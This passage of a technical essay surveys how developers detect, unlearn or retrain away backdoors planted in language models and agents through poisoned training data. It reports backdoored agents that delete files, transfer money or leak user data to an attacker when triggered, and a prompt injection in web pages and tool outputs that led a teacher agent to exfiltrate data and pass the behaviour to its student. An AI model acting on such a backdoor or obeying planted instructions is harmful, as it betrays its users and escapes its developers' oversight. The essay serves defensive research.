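∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example),

where the two gradients show how the loss on the output and the loss on the training example depend on the weights, and H, the Hessian, describes how those gradients themselves change as the weights change. An example gets a score of large magnitude if training on it moved the weights in a way that mattered for this output.

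These scores often miss the poison when used directly. Li and colleagues therefore alter the affected picture by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, pair it with a random label, and recompute every score. The alteration breaks the link between the poisoned examples and the output, so their scores fall consistently, while those of clean examples show no clear trend. The researchers repeat this with many alterations and flag the training examples whose scores fall sharply nearly every time. They then remove those examples and retrain, or apply an unlearning method to them.

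They tested this against three attacks on image classifiers, with between 125 and 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000, and found that it led to better unlearning than the five detection methods they compared it with. SSD and SCRUB greatly reduced accuracy when the flagged set contained many clean pictures, whereas retraining and further training on the remaining data worked well despite such mistakes. A developer whose filter misses poison therefore has reason to prefer dampening (SSD), and one whose filter raises many false alarms has reason to prefer retraining, though a filter can have both faults.

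### With the trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can write training examples that teach the model that nothing special follows the trigger. Bouger and colleagues suppressed backdoors this way by inserting the trigger into about 205 passages of ordinary text.

Unlike gradient ascent, this method gives the model a right answer. The difference is easiest to see in a classifier, which scores every class on a fixed list and turns the scores into probabilities. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) shows mathematically that gradient ascent on a poisoned example lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises every other class's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a triggered news story has a 90% probability of being labelled "sport", the attacker's choice, with 8% for "business" and 2% for "science".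 The next step raises the score of "business" four times as much as that of "science", whichever of them is correct, so the trigger may end up pushing stories into "business" instead.

The usual test can miss this effect, which is called trigger shifting. A developer who measures only how often the trigger produces "sport" will see the attack success rate fall to zero, even though the trigger still controls the answer.

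Chapagain and colleagues propose a remedy that trains the model on pairs, each consisting of a clean text and the same text with the trigger inserted. The training penalises any difference between the model's two sets of probabilities and any difference between the internal representations that lead to them. Two further terms reward correct answers on clean text and keep the weights close to their starting values. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how far they differ, is ε, then inserting the trigger changes the probability of any answer by at most √(ε/2). For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points.

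The bound applies only to the measured texts and triggers, and Chapagain and colleagues say it does not guarantee unlearning. In their tests on five language models, three of them with about 7 billion weights, the method improved accuracy on triggered texts and reduced trigger shifting compared with existing methods. All the tasks were text classification with two or four classes. The method also needs a trigger that the developer knows or can reconstruct.

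Training a model to respond the same way with and without the trigger makes sense if the trigger is a string of odd punctuation, which a clean model should usually ignore. But if an agent's trigger is a company's file path, the path is a meaningful part of the request, and an agent that gave the same command without it would be useless. The developer could instead pair the company's path with similar paths belonging to other companies and require the same kind of command for both. No experiment seems to have tried this.

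### With neither the trigger nor the poison

Fine-pruning, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs only clean data. The developer runs clean inputs through the network and records how active each neuron is. The developer then removes the least active neurons one at a time until accuracy on clean inputs begins to drop, and fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. Pruning targets neurons that respond only to the trigger. An attacker who expects pruning can move the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use, but fine-tuning can then change those neurons. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, either step alone may not be enough against sophisticated backdoors, but the combination weakened or removed some of them. Attackers have since designed backdoors to withstand clean fine-tuning, which makes the second step less reliable.

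A newer approach relies on the finding that removing one backdoor from a language model sometimes removes others. Bouger and colleagues put eight backdoors into the same model, then trained it to ignore one trigger at a time and tested the other seven. Training an 8-billion-weight Llama model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the switch to French, as did training it to ignore the trigger for capitals or the one for lower case. But the backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived almost every removal of a different backdoor.

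To find out why, the researchers measured how much each part of the network changed its response to a given trigger during each removal. A removal aimed at a different backdoor worked only when it changed the network in nearly the same way as a removal aimed at the backdoor itself. As that similarity grew, the attack's success rate stayed high and then dropped suddenly. The rank correlation between dissimilarity and remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95 in four models, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. This explains the pattern, but a defender can't use it to predict whether a removal will work on an unknown backdoor, because the comparison requires removing that backdoor directly.

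The effect also occurred with backdoors from pretraining. The developers of the Gaperon models had deliberately put French and German backdoors into the pretraining data, and removing one language-switching backdoor removed the other. However, all the triggers in these experiments had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any three strange words in a row, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. A normal-looking file path used as a trigger would not fit that pattern.

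The findings suggest a defence, which its proposers compare to vaccination. The developer plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger and hopes that any unknown backdoor disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested both steps on an agent with 8 billion weights. The attacker's backdoors responded to triggers such as a city, a range of internet addresses or the language of the request, and made the agent take actions such as deleting files or transferring money. The defender's backdoor always used a different trigger and action, because a real defender would not know the attacker's.

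The researchers ran 115 experiments, and in 15 of them the defender's own backdoor failed to take hold. In the other 100, planting it had these effects on the original:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, original action gone | 19 |
| Fully active | 15 |
| Partly active | 10 |

The widely quoted 56% therefore covers only the 100 experiments in which the defensive step worked. Planting a second backdoor erased the original in 49% of all 115 experiments. In 8 of the second row's 19 experiments, the old trigger set off the defender's planted action at least half the time.

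The next step, training the model to ignore the defender's trigger, worked much better. In 22 runs, the training examples simply completed the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of them. In another 18 runs, the model learned to mention the trigger and decline the planted instruction, and the rate fell below 5% in 14. But relatively few of the backdoors in these 40 runs had fully survived the first step, so the results provide less evidence about the hardest cases. The treatment can also leave a weak new backdoor in the model. In 3 of the 40 runs, the defender's backdoor still fired on 1% to 2% of triggered requests.

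Attackers can make the treatment less effective by planting several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four backdoors, the first step erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. The researchers then revealed one of the original triggers to the defender. Training against that trigger reduced the success rate of the other backdoors to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. In one of the exceptions, the defender removed a backdoor triggered by an internet address, but another, which sent money when the request was in French, still worked every time.

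The results also depended on which AI model wrote the sample conversations used to build the backdoor, something no defender could see. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived the first defensive step, with success rates of 54% to 77%, and rebuilt them using conversations written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at the start, but the same step erased four of the five. All the experiments used one agent model and one test environment, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a different model would respond.

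### Gone or only silent

A repair may remove a backdoor or only hide it. The clearest evidence that a backdoor can remain hidden comes from attempts to restore it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* found that repaired models quickly relearned the old behaviour when further fine-tuning included very few poisoned examples.

How much this matters depends on who can train the model after the repair. If only the developer can, and it checks its data, perhaps nobody will ever supply the poisoned examples. A developer who releases the weights, or lets customers fine-tune the model, gives the attacker another chance. In the running case, the 5,000 undiscovered documents could also revive the backdoor if the developer used the same corpus again.

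*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found traces of the old trigger inside repaired agents. The researchers used a technique that estimates which words the model's internal state is making more likely at each layer. In an agent with an active backdoor, trigger-related words dominated the later layers. After the repair, the agent behaved normally when given the trigger, and ordinary words dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words remained among the ten strongest candidates at intermediate layers. The illustration covers only one backdoor. A trace of recognition is not in itself dangerous, since a clean model also recognises that a request is in French. The trace would matter if it made the backdoor easier to revive, which these experiments did not test.

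The usual success rate can also miss changes in what the backdoor does. For some backdoors that the researchers had counted as erased, the trigger now set off the defender's planted action. A test that checks only for the original payload misses this, just as it misses trigger shifting in classifiers. A better test gives the repaired model the same prompts with and without the trigger and checks for any difference that the trigger's ordinary meaning does not explain. To check how thoroughly the repair removed the backdoor, the developer can fine-tune copies of the repaired model and a comparable model that was never exposed to the backdoor on the same few poisoned examples, and see whether the repaired one learns the backdoor faster.

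### Unlearning as a way to attack

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask companies to delete their data, and a company that honours such requests in its models needs an unlearning routine. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a series of studies in which attackers exploit such routines, in some cases despite the unlearning method's mathematical guarantees.

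*Hidden Poison*, a 2023 paper by Di and colleagues, describes an attack in which the attacker contributes two sets of training examples, one that would corrupt the model and one that cancels the effect of the first. The trained model behaves normally and passes its tests. The attacker then asks the company to delete the second set, and if the company complies, the corruption appears. Even perfect unlearning, which achieves retrain-equivalence, doesn't prevent this, because a model retrained without the second set would still be trained on the first.

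A developer should therefore treat each deletion as a change to the training data and repeat its safety tests afterwards. It should also be careful with its lists of suspected poison, because SSD and SCRUB lose accuracy when the list contains many clean examples. An attacker who could make clean documents look poisoned might get the developer to damage its own model.

### Repairing the model in the running case

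The experiments favour training the model on text that contains the trigger followed by normal continuations, rather than running an unlearning method on all 495,000 triggered documents the developer has found. Gradient ascent on all of those documents would also train the model against their ordinary prose, which would remove some of its general ability. Training on triggered text with normal continuations also takes far less compute. Bouger and colleagues used 84 million tokens in their runs, less than a thousandth of the 100 billion in the developer's pretraining.

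The source of the clean text used for the repair also matters. If the developer takes 84 million tokens from its filtered corpus, it can expect them to include about four of the undiscovered poisoned documents. A heavier method that used a tenth as much text as the original pretraining would include about 500, twice the number that implanted the gibberish backdoor. The developer can avoid this problem by using text from a trusted source.

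The effect of the repair then depends on the 5,000 documents that the filter missed. If they use the same trigger as the others, the repair works against them too, because it changes the model's response to the trigger, whichever documents produced that response. In that case the repaired model could be safer than a retrained one, which would learn from those 5,000 documents with nothing to counteract them. Results from image classifiers with partly discovered poison suggest the same, though nobody has compared repair with retraining for a language model pretrained on poisoned text.

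If the missed documents use a different trigger, the repair has to remove a backdoor it didn't target. Repairs often carry over between similar backdoors, but the fixed-sentence and French money-transfer backdoors survived. The developer could improve the odds by planting and removing a few backdoors of its own, though it would then have to test for those too.

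## When does retraining give a clean model?

A repaired model always has the poison in its history, whereas a retrained one need not. Training turns a set of inputs into weights:

weights = Train(starting weights, data, labels, code, random choices).

If none of the inputs to retraining depends on the poisoned documents, the new weights don't either, whatever trigger the attacker chose, so nobody has to find the backdoor first. The claim of independent source is strongest in this case, and *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) treats retraining from scratch as proof that a piece of data has no influence left. But developers who retrain tend to reuse the web crawl, the filters, the training code and sometimes the old model, and each of these can bring the poison back.

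### What has to be clean

Whether retraining gives a clean model depends mostly on the starting weights. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored agents that leaked user information to an attacker's server, then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. For web-browsing tasks, the clean examples came from the same collection as the poisoned ones, with the poison removed. The backdoor still fired 100% of the time on these tasks and more than 90% of the time on tool-use tasks. Retraining on clean data is therefore little evidence that a model is clean if the training began from the old weights.

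An earlier checkpoint would be safe if the developer had saved it before training reached the first poisoned document. In the running case, 500,000 poisoned documents spread evenly over 100 billion tokens come to one every 200,000 tokens, so the first would appear after about 0.0002% of the run, before any useful checkpoint.

Boisvert and colleagues also poisoned a student without touching its dataset or its teacher's weights. They hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs for any agent reading them to send data to the attacker. The teacher, a larger model collecting demonstrations, sometimes obeyed, and the recordings became training examples for the student. A check of the teacher's own training history would not have revealed the problem. After training, the student obeyed the same instructions in 100% of tool-use tasks and 91.65% of web tasks. An untrained student also obeyed them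 in 17% and 41% of those tasks, respectively, because the trigger was itself an instruction, and the rest of the effect came from the recordings.

| Input | What an independent source requires | How the poison could return |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Nothing from the attacker | The filter misses some documents |
| Starting weights | Fresh random numbers, or a model with a clean history | The developer resumes from an old checkpoint |
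| Labels and grades | People or unexposed models produced them | The old model scores the new model's answers |
| Teacher models | No exposure, and no contact with the attacker's pages or tools | A web page misleads the teacher during data collection |
| Code and tools | A trusted origin for the training software and filters | An altered program adds poisoned examples |

Signatures and lineage records help establish these facts. However, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that such records do not by themselves show that a component behaves safely. For example, a valid signature on a backdoored checkpoint only identifies its publisher.

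### What the filter leaves behind

Most retraining will fail the first condition in the table to some degree, because nobody can read 100 billion tokens. What remains depends on the filter's recall, the share of the poisoned documents that it finds:

documents left = documents planted × (1 − recall).

If 500,000 are planted and recall is 99%, 5,000 remain, or about 0.001% of the tokens. This dose is between the two lowest that Hu and colleagues tried with the punctuation trigger, and their largest agent still occasionally produced the payload at both.

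If an attacker planted 500,000 documents, the developer would need a recall of 99.95% to get down to 250, the number that implanted the gibberish backdoor, and 99.98% to get down to 100, which failed to implant it. The attacker can raise the required recall by planting more documents. With 5 million planted, a recall of 99.95% would leave 2,500.

These targets are rough. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain as much text as 2,100 of the 200-token documents in the running case. If the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, a recall of 99.58% would be enough to match that dose. Hu and colleagues' harder payload also had no measurable effect in the five runs with 250 documents. But their company-path trigger worked far more often than the punctuation trigger at the full dose, and it might do so at low doses too. The low-dose figures are noisy,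 since each comes from a single run.

Near a threshold, a slightly better filter can make a large difference. In Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use experiments, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of about 1%, and 100 gave 97%. They screened the examples from the misled teachers with four guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content, but none caught nearly enough of the poison. On web data, the best one caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples, with no false alarms. That left more than 370 of 1,242, and 225 had been enough to produce some successful attacks. On tool-use data, the strictest guard model caught 20.8% of the poisoned examples and flagged half of the harmless ones.

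Showing that a filter has high recall takes a large test. Even if the filter catches every known poisoned document it is tested on, the developer needs about 6,000 of them to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.05%, since 0.9995^6000 is roughly 5%. The test documents must also resemble the attacker's, including those the developer has never seen.

False alarms do little harm when a developer retrains a model, so the filter can be crude. Discarding a whole website because of one suspicious page loses some good text but may also remove poison that no classifier would have recognised. The strictest filter keeps only sources that the developer can vouch for.

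### Retraining only part of a model

Full retraining is expensive, so Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method that makes later removals cheaper. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between them.
2. Within a shard, training begins on one slice of the data and adds the others one by one. The developer saves the weights before each addition.
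3. When the system is in use, the models vote on the answer.
4. To remove an example, the developer goes back to the weights saved before its slice and retrains that one model from there.

With 20 shards and 50 slices, removing a single example can be up to 510 times faster than full retraining. The speed-up shrinks quickly as removals accumulate. It measured 4.63 times for 8 removals from a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times for 18 removals from a set of house-number pictures. Sharding stops saving time once the number of removals reaches about three times the number of shards.

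With 20 shards, a random example falls outside a given shard with probability 0.95, so after 60 removals the expected number of untouched shards is 20 × 0.95^60, or about one. Suppose the developer in the running case had used 20 shards and a better search later identified the 5,000 missed documents. Each shard would contain about 250 of them, and the chance that a given shard contains none is 0.95^5000, or about 10^−111. Slicing would hardly help, because the first of a shard's 50 slices would be clean less than 1% of the time. The developer would have to retrain nearly every model from the beginning.

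Sharding by source would work better if the attacker had used only a few sites. Achille and colleagues point out that a developer can put all the data from one source into one shard and later drop that shard with almost no computation. But a model trained on a single kind of source tends to be biased towards it, and an attacker who posts comments across the web would still reach most of the shards.

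Sharding also makes the models weaker, because each learns from less data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, SISA with 20 shards lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points (counting an answer as correct if the right label was in the top five). Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy on hard tasks to about 2 points by starting every model from one that was already pretrained. For a language model with poisoned pretraining data, this would mean starting every shard's model from one trained on the poison. They designed SISA to honour people's requests to delete personal data, which usually arrive a few at a time, rather than to deal with poisoning.

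### Poison that passes through another model

If the developer retrains from random weights on clean web text but has the old model write some of the post-training examples, the new model may inherit something that no search of those examples would find.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

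The effect makes more sense when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change to those weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let J describe how the model's outputs on number sequences respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with Δ is

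Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student's weights at least partly in the direction that produced the preference. A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee, because the same change in output would require a different change in its weights.

Early tests supported this account. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls*, training on answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters improved a student with the same base model, but did not improve one from another family. If transfer required shared starting weights, a developer could safely use the old model's outputs as long as the new model started from new random weights.

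They turned out not to be necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied one shared property at a time in small models. It measured how often, and by how much, a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
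|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Different starting weights greatly weaken the effect but don't eliminate it. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged their language skills, so ordinary training might transfer less. A developer who retrains should also choose a new random seed, because reusing the old one to make the two models easier to compare can give them the same starting weights, which made transfer more common in Pythia.

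The effect is clearly sensitive to the set-up, and researchers disagree about how robust it is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model that had acquired a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with all the weights trained, so LoRA is not essential, though their model had only 160 million weights.

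Ordinary prose may be a more serious route than numbers. Gisler and colleagues had a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and kept only the paraphrases that another model judged faithful. Training on them raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 19 points, and the increase was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. Transfer was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and the teacher and student were the same model. Still, a developer who uses the old model to rewrite web text for training the new one would be doing much the same thing.

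Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, showed that prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another. They instructed a teacher model to favour a person, country or religion while answering general questions briefly. They removed any answer visibly connected to the target, then tried eleven further defences. A language model given an exact description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more, but not reliably. With paraphrasing, the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as the favourite fell from 80% to 60% for GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 24% for a smaller version.

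Their attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Dilution should therefore weaken this kind of influence, whereas a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor in a corpus of any size. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of the teacher's answers, so the effect would be much weaker if a developer used the old model to generate 1% of the post-training data.

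A backdoor is harder to pass on than a preference, because the student has to learn when to act as well as what to do. The teachers in *Beyond Owls* answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names, and their students did so on 23.5%. Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which carry far more information than the numbers themselves. A student trained only on the numbers first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate never exceeded 17%.

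*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found the same difference with backdoors that made a model refuse requests. These backdoors passed weakly through the teacher's text and much more strongly through its probabilities. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), backdoors from earlier research fired about 20% of the time in the teachers and less than 6% in students trained on clean prompts. The clean prompts gave the students no signal about the trigger. However, backdoors designed to survive distillation did transfer to the students.

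Passing data through several generations of models does not reliably clean it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive student models, and the traits decayed in some cases and held steady in others.

None of this proves that a new model trained on the old one's outputs has a backdoor, but the developer still has to test it and show that any inherited effect is too weak to matter.

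### The same problem in compilers

Ken Thompson described a version of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson described a compiler altered in two ways. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both alterations again. Even if the compiler's source code was clean, anyone who rebuilt the compiler from it would still get a sabotaged one, because the altered compiler did the rebuilding.

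David A. Wheeler developed a remedy, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's clean source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler should behave as the source code specifies, although its machine code will look different. The tester uses it to compile the same source code again, then compares the output bit by bit with the suspect compiler's binary. If compilation is deterministic and the suspect compiler has not been sabotaged, the two are identical. The second compiler can have flaws, as long as it does not contain the same sabotage.

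An old model that writes training data for its successor may pass on a backdoor, as Thompson's compiler did. Applying Wheeler's solution would mean using a teacher with a different history, which may have faults of its own but is unlikely to share this attacker's trigger. Wheeler's final comparison doesn't work for models, because two teachers produce different training data and therefore different weights, even if neither is poisoned. A developer could make its training exactly repeatable and check that the recorded inputs produce the released weights. But a match would show only that the record is accurate, and the record might include the poisoned documents. Programmers can read a compiler's source code for sabotage, but the closest equivalent for a model is its whole training set, which is much harder to check.

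### Using several models at once

If the developer can't be sure that any one model is clean, it can train several and rely on what they have in common. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a method with a proof. The user chooses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method then works in rounds:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it produce an answer.
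2. Work out the probability that each of the k models would have given this exact answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If no answer passes within R rounds, decline to answer.

Over R rounds, the chance of a harmful answer is then at most R times the average risk of the s safest of the k models. Suppose one of three models has a backdoor and outputs the payload with probability 0.9 after the trigger, while the other two output it with probability one in a million. Picking a model at random would produce the payload 30% of the time. With s = 2, the probability is about one in a million per round, so the risk over ten rounds stays below one in 100,000. To defeat this protection, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, or at least two of the three in this example.

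However, the method often gives no answer. The chance of this depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models and an overlap of 0.2 between the two safe ones, the chance of getting no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or 35% after 10 rounds and about 1% after 44. Two safe language models may have almost no overlap on a long answer, since they rarely choose the same words. The method is better suited to short, constrained outputs such as a yes-or-no decision, and perhaps to an agent's commands.

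The main difficulty in the running case is that three models trained on the same filtered crawl would all learn from the same 5,000 documents, even if their random seeds differed. The developer would need corpora that one attacker is unlikely to have reached, and would have to pay for each training run.

The same idea can protect a student from a bad teacher. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) trained students only on what several teachers agreed on, checking token by token. Even when three of the four teachers had learned to give bad medical advice, the method kept bad medical answers to 2.5–5% and preserved the skill that all four had learned. One version falls back on the base model whenever the teachers disagree about a change, so a backdoor in the base model could survive.

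### What the old model may influence

A retraining team can't forget what it knows about the old model. The two questions in *Murray*, about the agents' motive and what reached the magistrate, suggest how to treat that knowledge. For each choice, the team can ask whether it would have done the same without the old model, and whether anything the old model produced could carry the poison into the new weights.

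The second question usually matters more, and the amount of information passed on gives a rough guide. Reusing a learning rate that worked well last time passes on a few bits, while a trigger and a command totalling 200 characters take about 1,600 bits to write down. The learning rate may affect how easily the new model learns a backdoor from other data, but it cannot contain one. If the old model decides which of 100 million documents to keep, it makes 100 million yes-or-no choices, which is more than enough to encode a hidden pattern. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) lists a data-selection method among the known ways models can covertly influence other models, so the old model shouldn't choose the data even if it writes none of it.

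Counting bits can understate the harm, because a single yes-or-no choice can put a poisoned dataset into the new corpus. If the team chose that dataset because the old model scored well after training on it, *Murray*'s first question is a better guide than the bit count. The team would have to show that it had other reasons for the choice, preferably with a record made before anyone tested the old model.

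Reusing the list of poisoned documents is less of a concern. The list comes from investigating the attack, but the team uses it only to leave text out of the new training set. Likewise, testing the new model with the known trigger doesn't contaminate it, as long as the results don't become training data.

### Whether it is worth the cost

Retraining repeats the most expensive part of development, while repairing a known backdoor can take less than a thousandth as much text. Achille and colleagues considered retraining impractical for very large models if a developer had to do it after every request to remove data. Retraining once after a poisoning incident is more practical, especially if the company already plans to pretrain a successor. The only extra costs are then starting that run earlier and checking the data better.

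Having the old model generate a new training set could save money, but a backdoor may pass through the generated data even if it resembles nothing in the original. Achille and colleagues describe such a "clean room" for copyright, where the aim is to avoid copying particular works. The synthetic data preserves the general patterns of the original while staying far from any protected work. Lower accuracy is a less basic problem. In their example, a flower classifier trained on synthetic pictures was right 52% of the time, against 96% with the real ones, though synthetic data has become much more useful since 2023.

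Retraining is most valuable when the developer doesn't know all the triggers. If the 495,000 documents contain a second backdoor that nobody has noticed, retraining without them removes it too. Repair works better against missed documents that use the known trigger, so the developer can retrain on the filtered text and then use examples from a trusted source to train the new model to ignore that trigger. The remaining danger would be an unknown trigger that appears only in the 5,000 missed documents.

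## Can it be shown that the poison made no difference?

The developer in the running case can't claim an independent source for what its retrained model learned from the 5,000 documents that the filter missed. It could instead claim inevitable discovery, arguing that the model would have turned out the same without them. Some methods can prove this for small models or small amounts of poison. Methods that cover unidentified documents work only if the developer builds them into the training from the start.

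### Defining "no difference"

Two training runs on the same data give different weights, so a definition has to compare the probabilities of outcomes rather than individual models. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, proposed one that they call certified removal. Let D be the training data, F the part to remove, A the training procedure and R the repair. The repair meets the standard if, for every set S of possible models,

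P[R(A(D)) is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D without F) is in S] + δ

P[A(D without F) is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[R(A(D)) is in S] + δ.

ε limits how far the ratio of the two probabilities can be from 1, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. Full retraining without F makes both zero. Formally, retrain-equivalence means that ε and δ are both zero or very small.

The definition is powerful because S can be any set of models. If S is the set of models that produce the payload on more than 1% of triggered prompts, and retraining would give such a model with probability 0.1%, then a repair with ε = 1 gives one with probability at most 0.27%, plus δ, even if nobody knows the trigger. The second inequality applies the same kind of limit in the other direction, so a repair that usually destroys an ability that retraining would preserve cannot meet the standard with a small ε and δ.

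A repaired model can have nearly the same weights as a retrained one and still reveal that a removed example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple linear model in which each training example affects only one weight. If the model is trained without a given example, the corresponding weight stays at exactly zero. If a repair leaves that weight at 0.0001, anyone who inspects it can tell that the example was used. Certified removal therefore needs random noise large enough to hide any difference the repair leaves.

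The guarantee also covers only the documents in F, which the developer has to list. It could support a claim about the 495,000 documents the filter found, but not about the 5,000 it missed, because those are in the training data on both sides of the comparison.

### Certifying a repair

Guo and colleagues achieved certified removal for linear models, whose training loss has a single lowest point. They calculate how far that point moves when an example is removed, shift the weights accordingly, and rely on noise added during the original training to hide the small remaining error. On a scene-recognition task, a model that could handle more than 10,000 removals before needing retraining was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary one. But its linear layer used features from a network trained on other data, and nothing had to be removed from that network, whereas in the running case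 the poison is in the underlying network itself.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, extended the guarantee to networks of any shape. Their method fine-tunes the exposed model on the remaining data, but with noise:

θ(next) = θ − η (clipped gradient + λθ) + random noise,

where θ stands for the weights, η is the learning rate and λ sets how strongly each step pulls the weights towards zero. The exposed model and a clean retrained one start from different weights. Shrinking any oversized set of weights to a fixed maximum length limits the initial distance between them. Clipping the gradients limits how far each step can push them apart, and the noise blurs the difference that remains.

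Koloskova and colleagues used networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights in their main experiments. The larger one classified small pictures into ten classes. After a tenth of its training data was removed, the method needed 23 passes through the rest to reach 50% accuracy, while retraining needed 30. The noisy steps first reduced accuracy to almost nothing, but the network recovered quickly. They expect the method to become harder to use as networks grow, because it adds noise to every weight.

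In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) found that the same kind of noisy fine-tuning cut a small image transformer's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. They also proved that the existing analysis requires a minimum amount of noise at every step, however many steps the developer takes, although a different proof might require less.

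The certificate requires so much computation because the standard proof covers any starting weights, including those of a random, untrained network. Suppose that a repair of T steps reliably produced a good model from the exposed one. By the guarantee, the same T steps would be almost as likely to produce a good model from random weights, so the developer would have found a way to retrain in T steps. A repair certified for every starting point therefore can't both reliably produce a good model and take far fewer steps than retraining.

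Their remedy adds noise to one block of weights at a time and assumes that the exposed and retrained models start reasonably close together. The method greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on small image tasks, but its certificate depends on an estimate of the distance to the retrained model, which the developer hoped to avoid training. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, lists other ways to obtain guarantees for deep networks, including approximations of Guo and colleagues' correction that change only the most important weights.

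The meaning of these guarantees also depends on how they define the reference model. Koloskova and colleagues compare the repaired model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure. If the noise ruins both equally, the certificate still validly shows that the poison makes no difference, but the developer may be left with a worse model than plain retraining would have produced.

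### Limiting every document in advance

Differential privacy avoids the need for a list by limiting the effect of every document before training begins. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one document and any set S of models,

P[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) is in S] + δ.

Differential privacy requires almost the same inequality as certified removal, but with no repair step. Guo and colleagues point out that a differentially private model already meets the standard for certified removal of any single document, so the developer doesn't have to do anything to remove it. Achille and colleagues called differential privacy the "gold standard" for this reason, though in 2023 they considered it untested on models with hundreds of billions of weights.

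The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and adds noise to every training step. Clipping limits how far a single document can move the weights, and the noise hides that movement.

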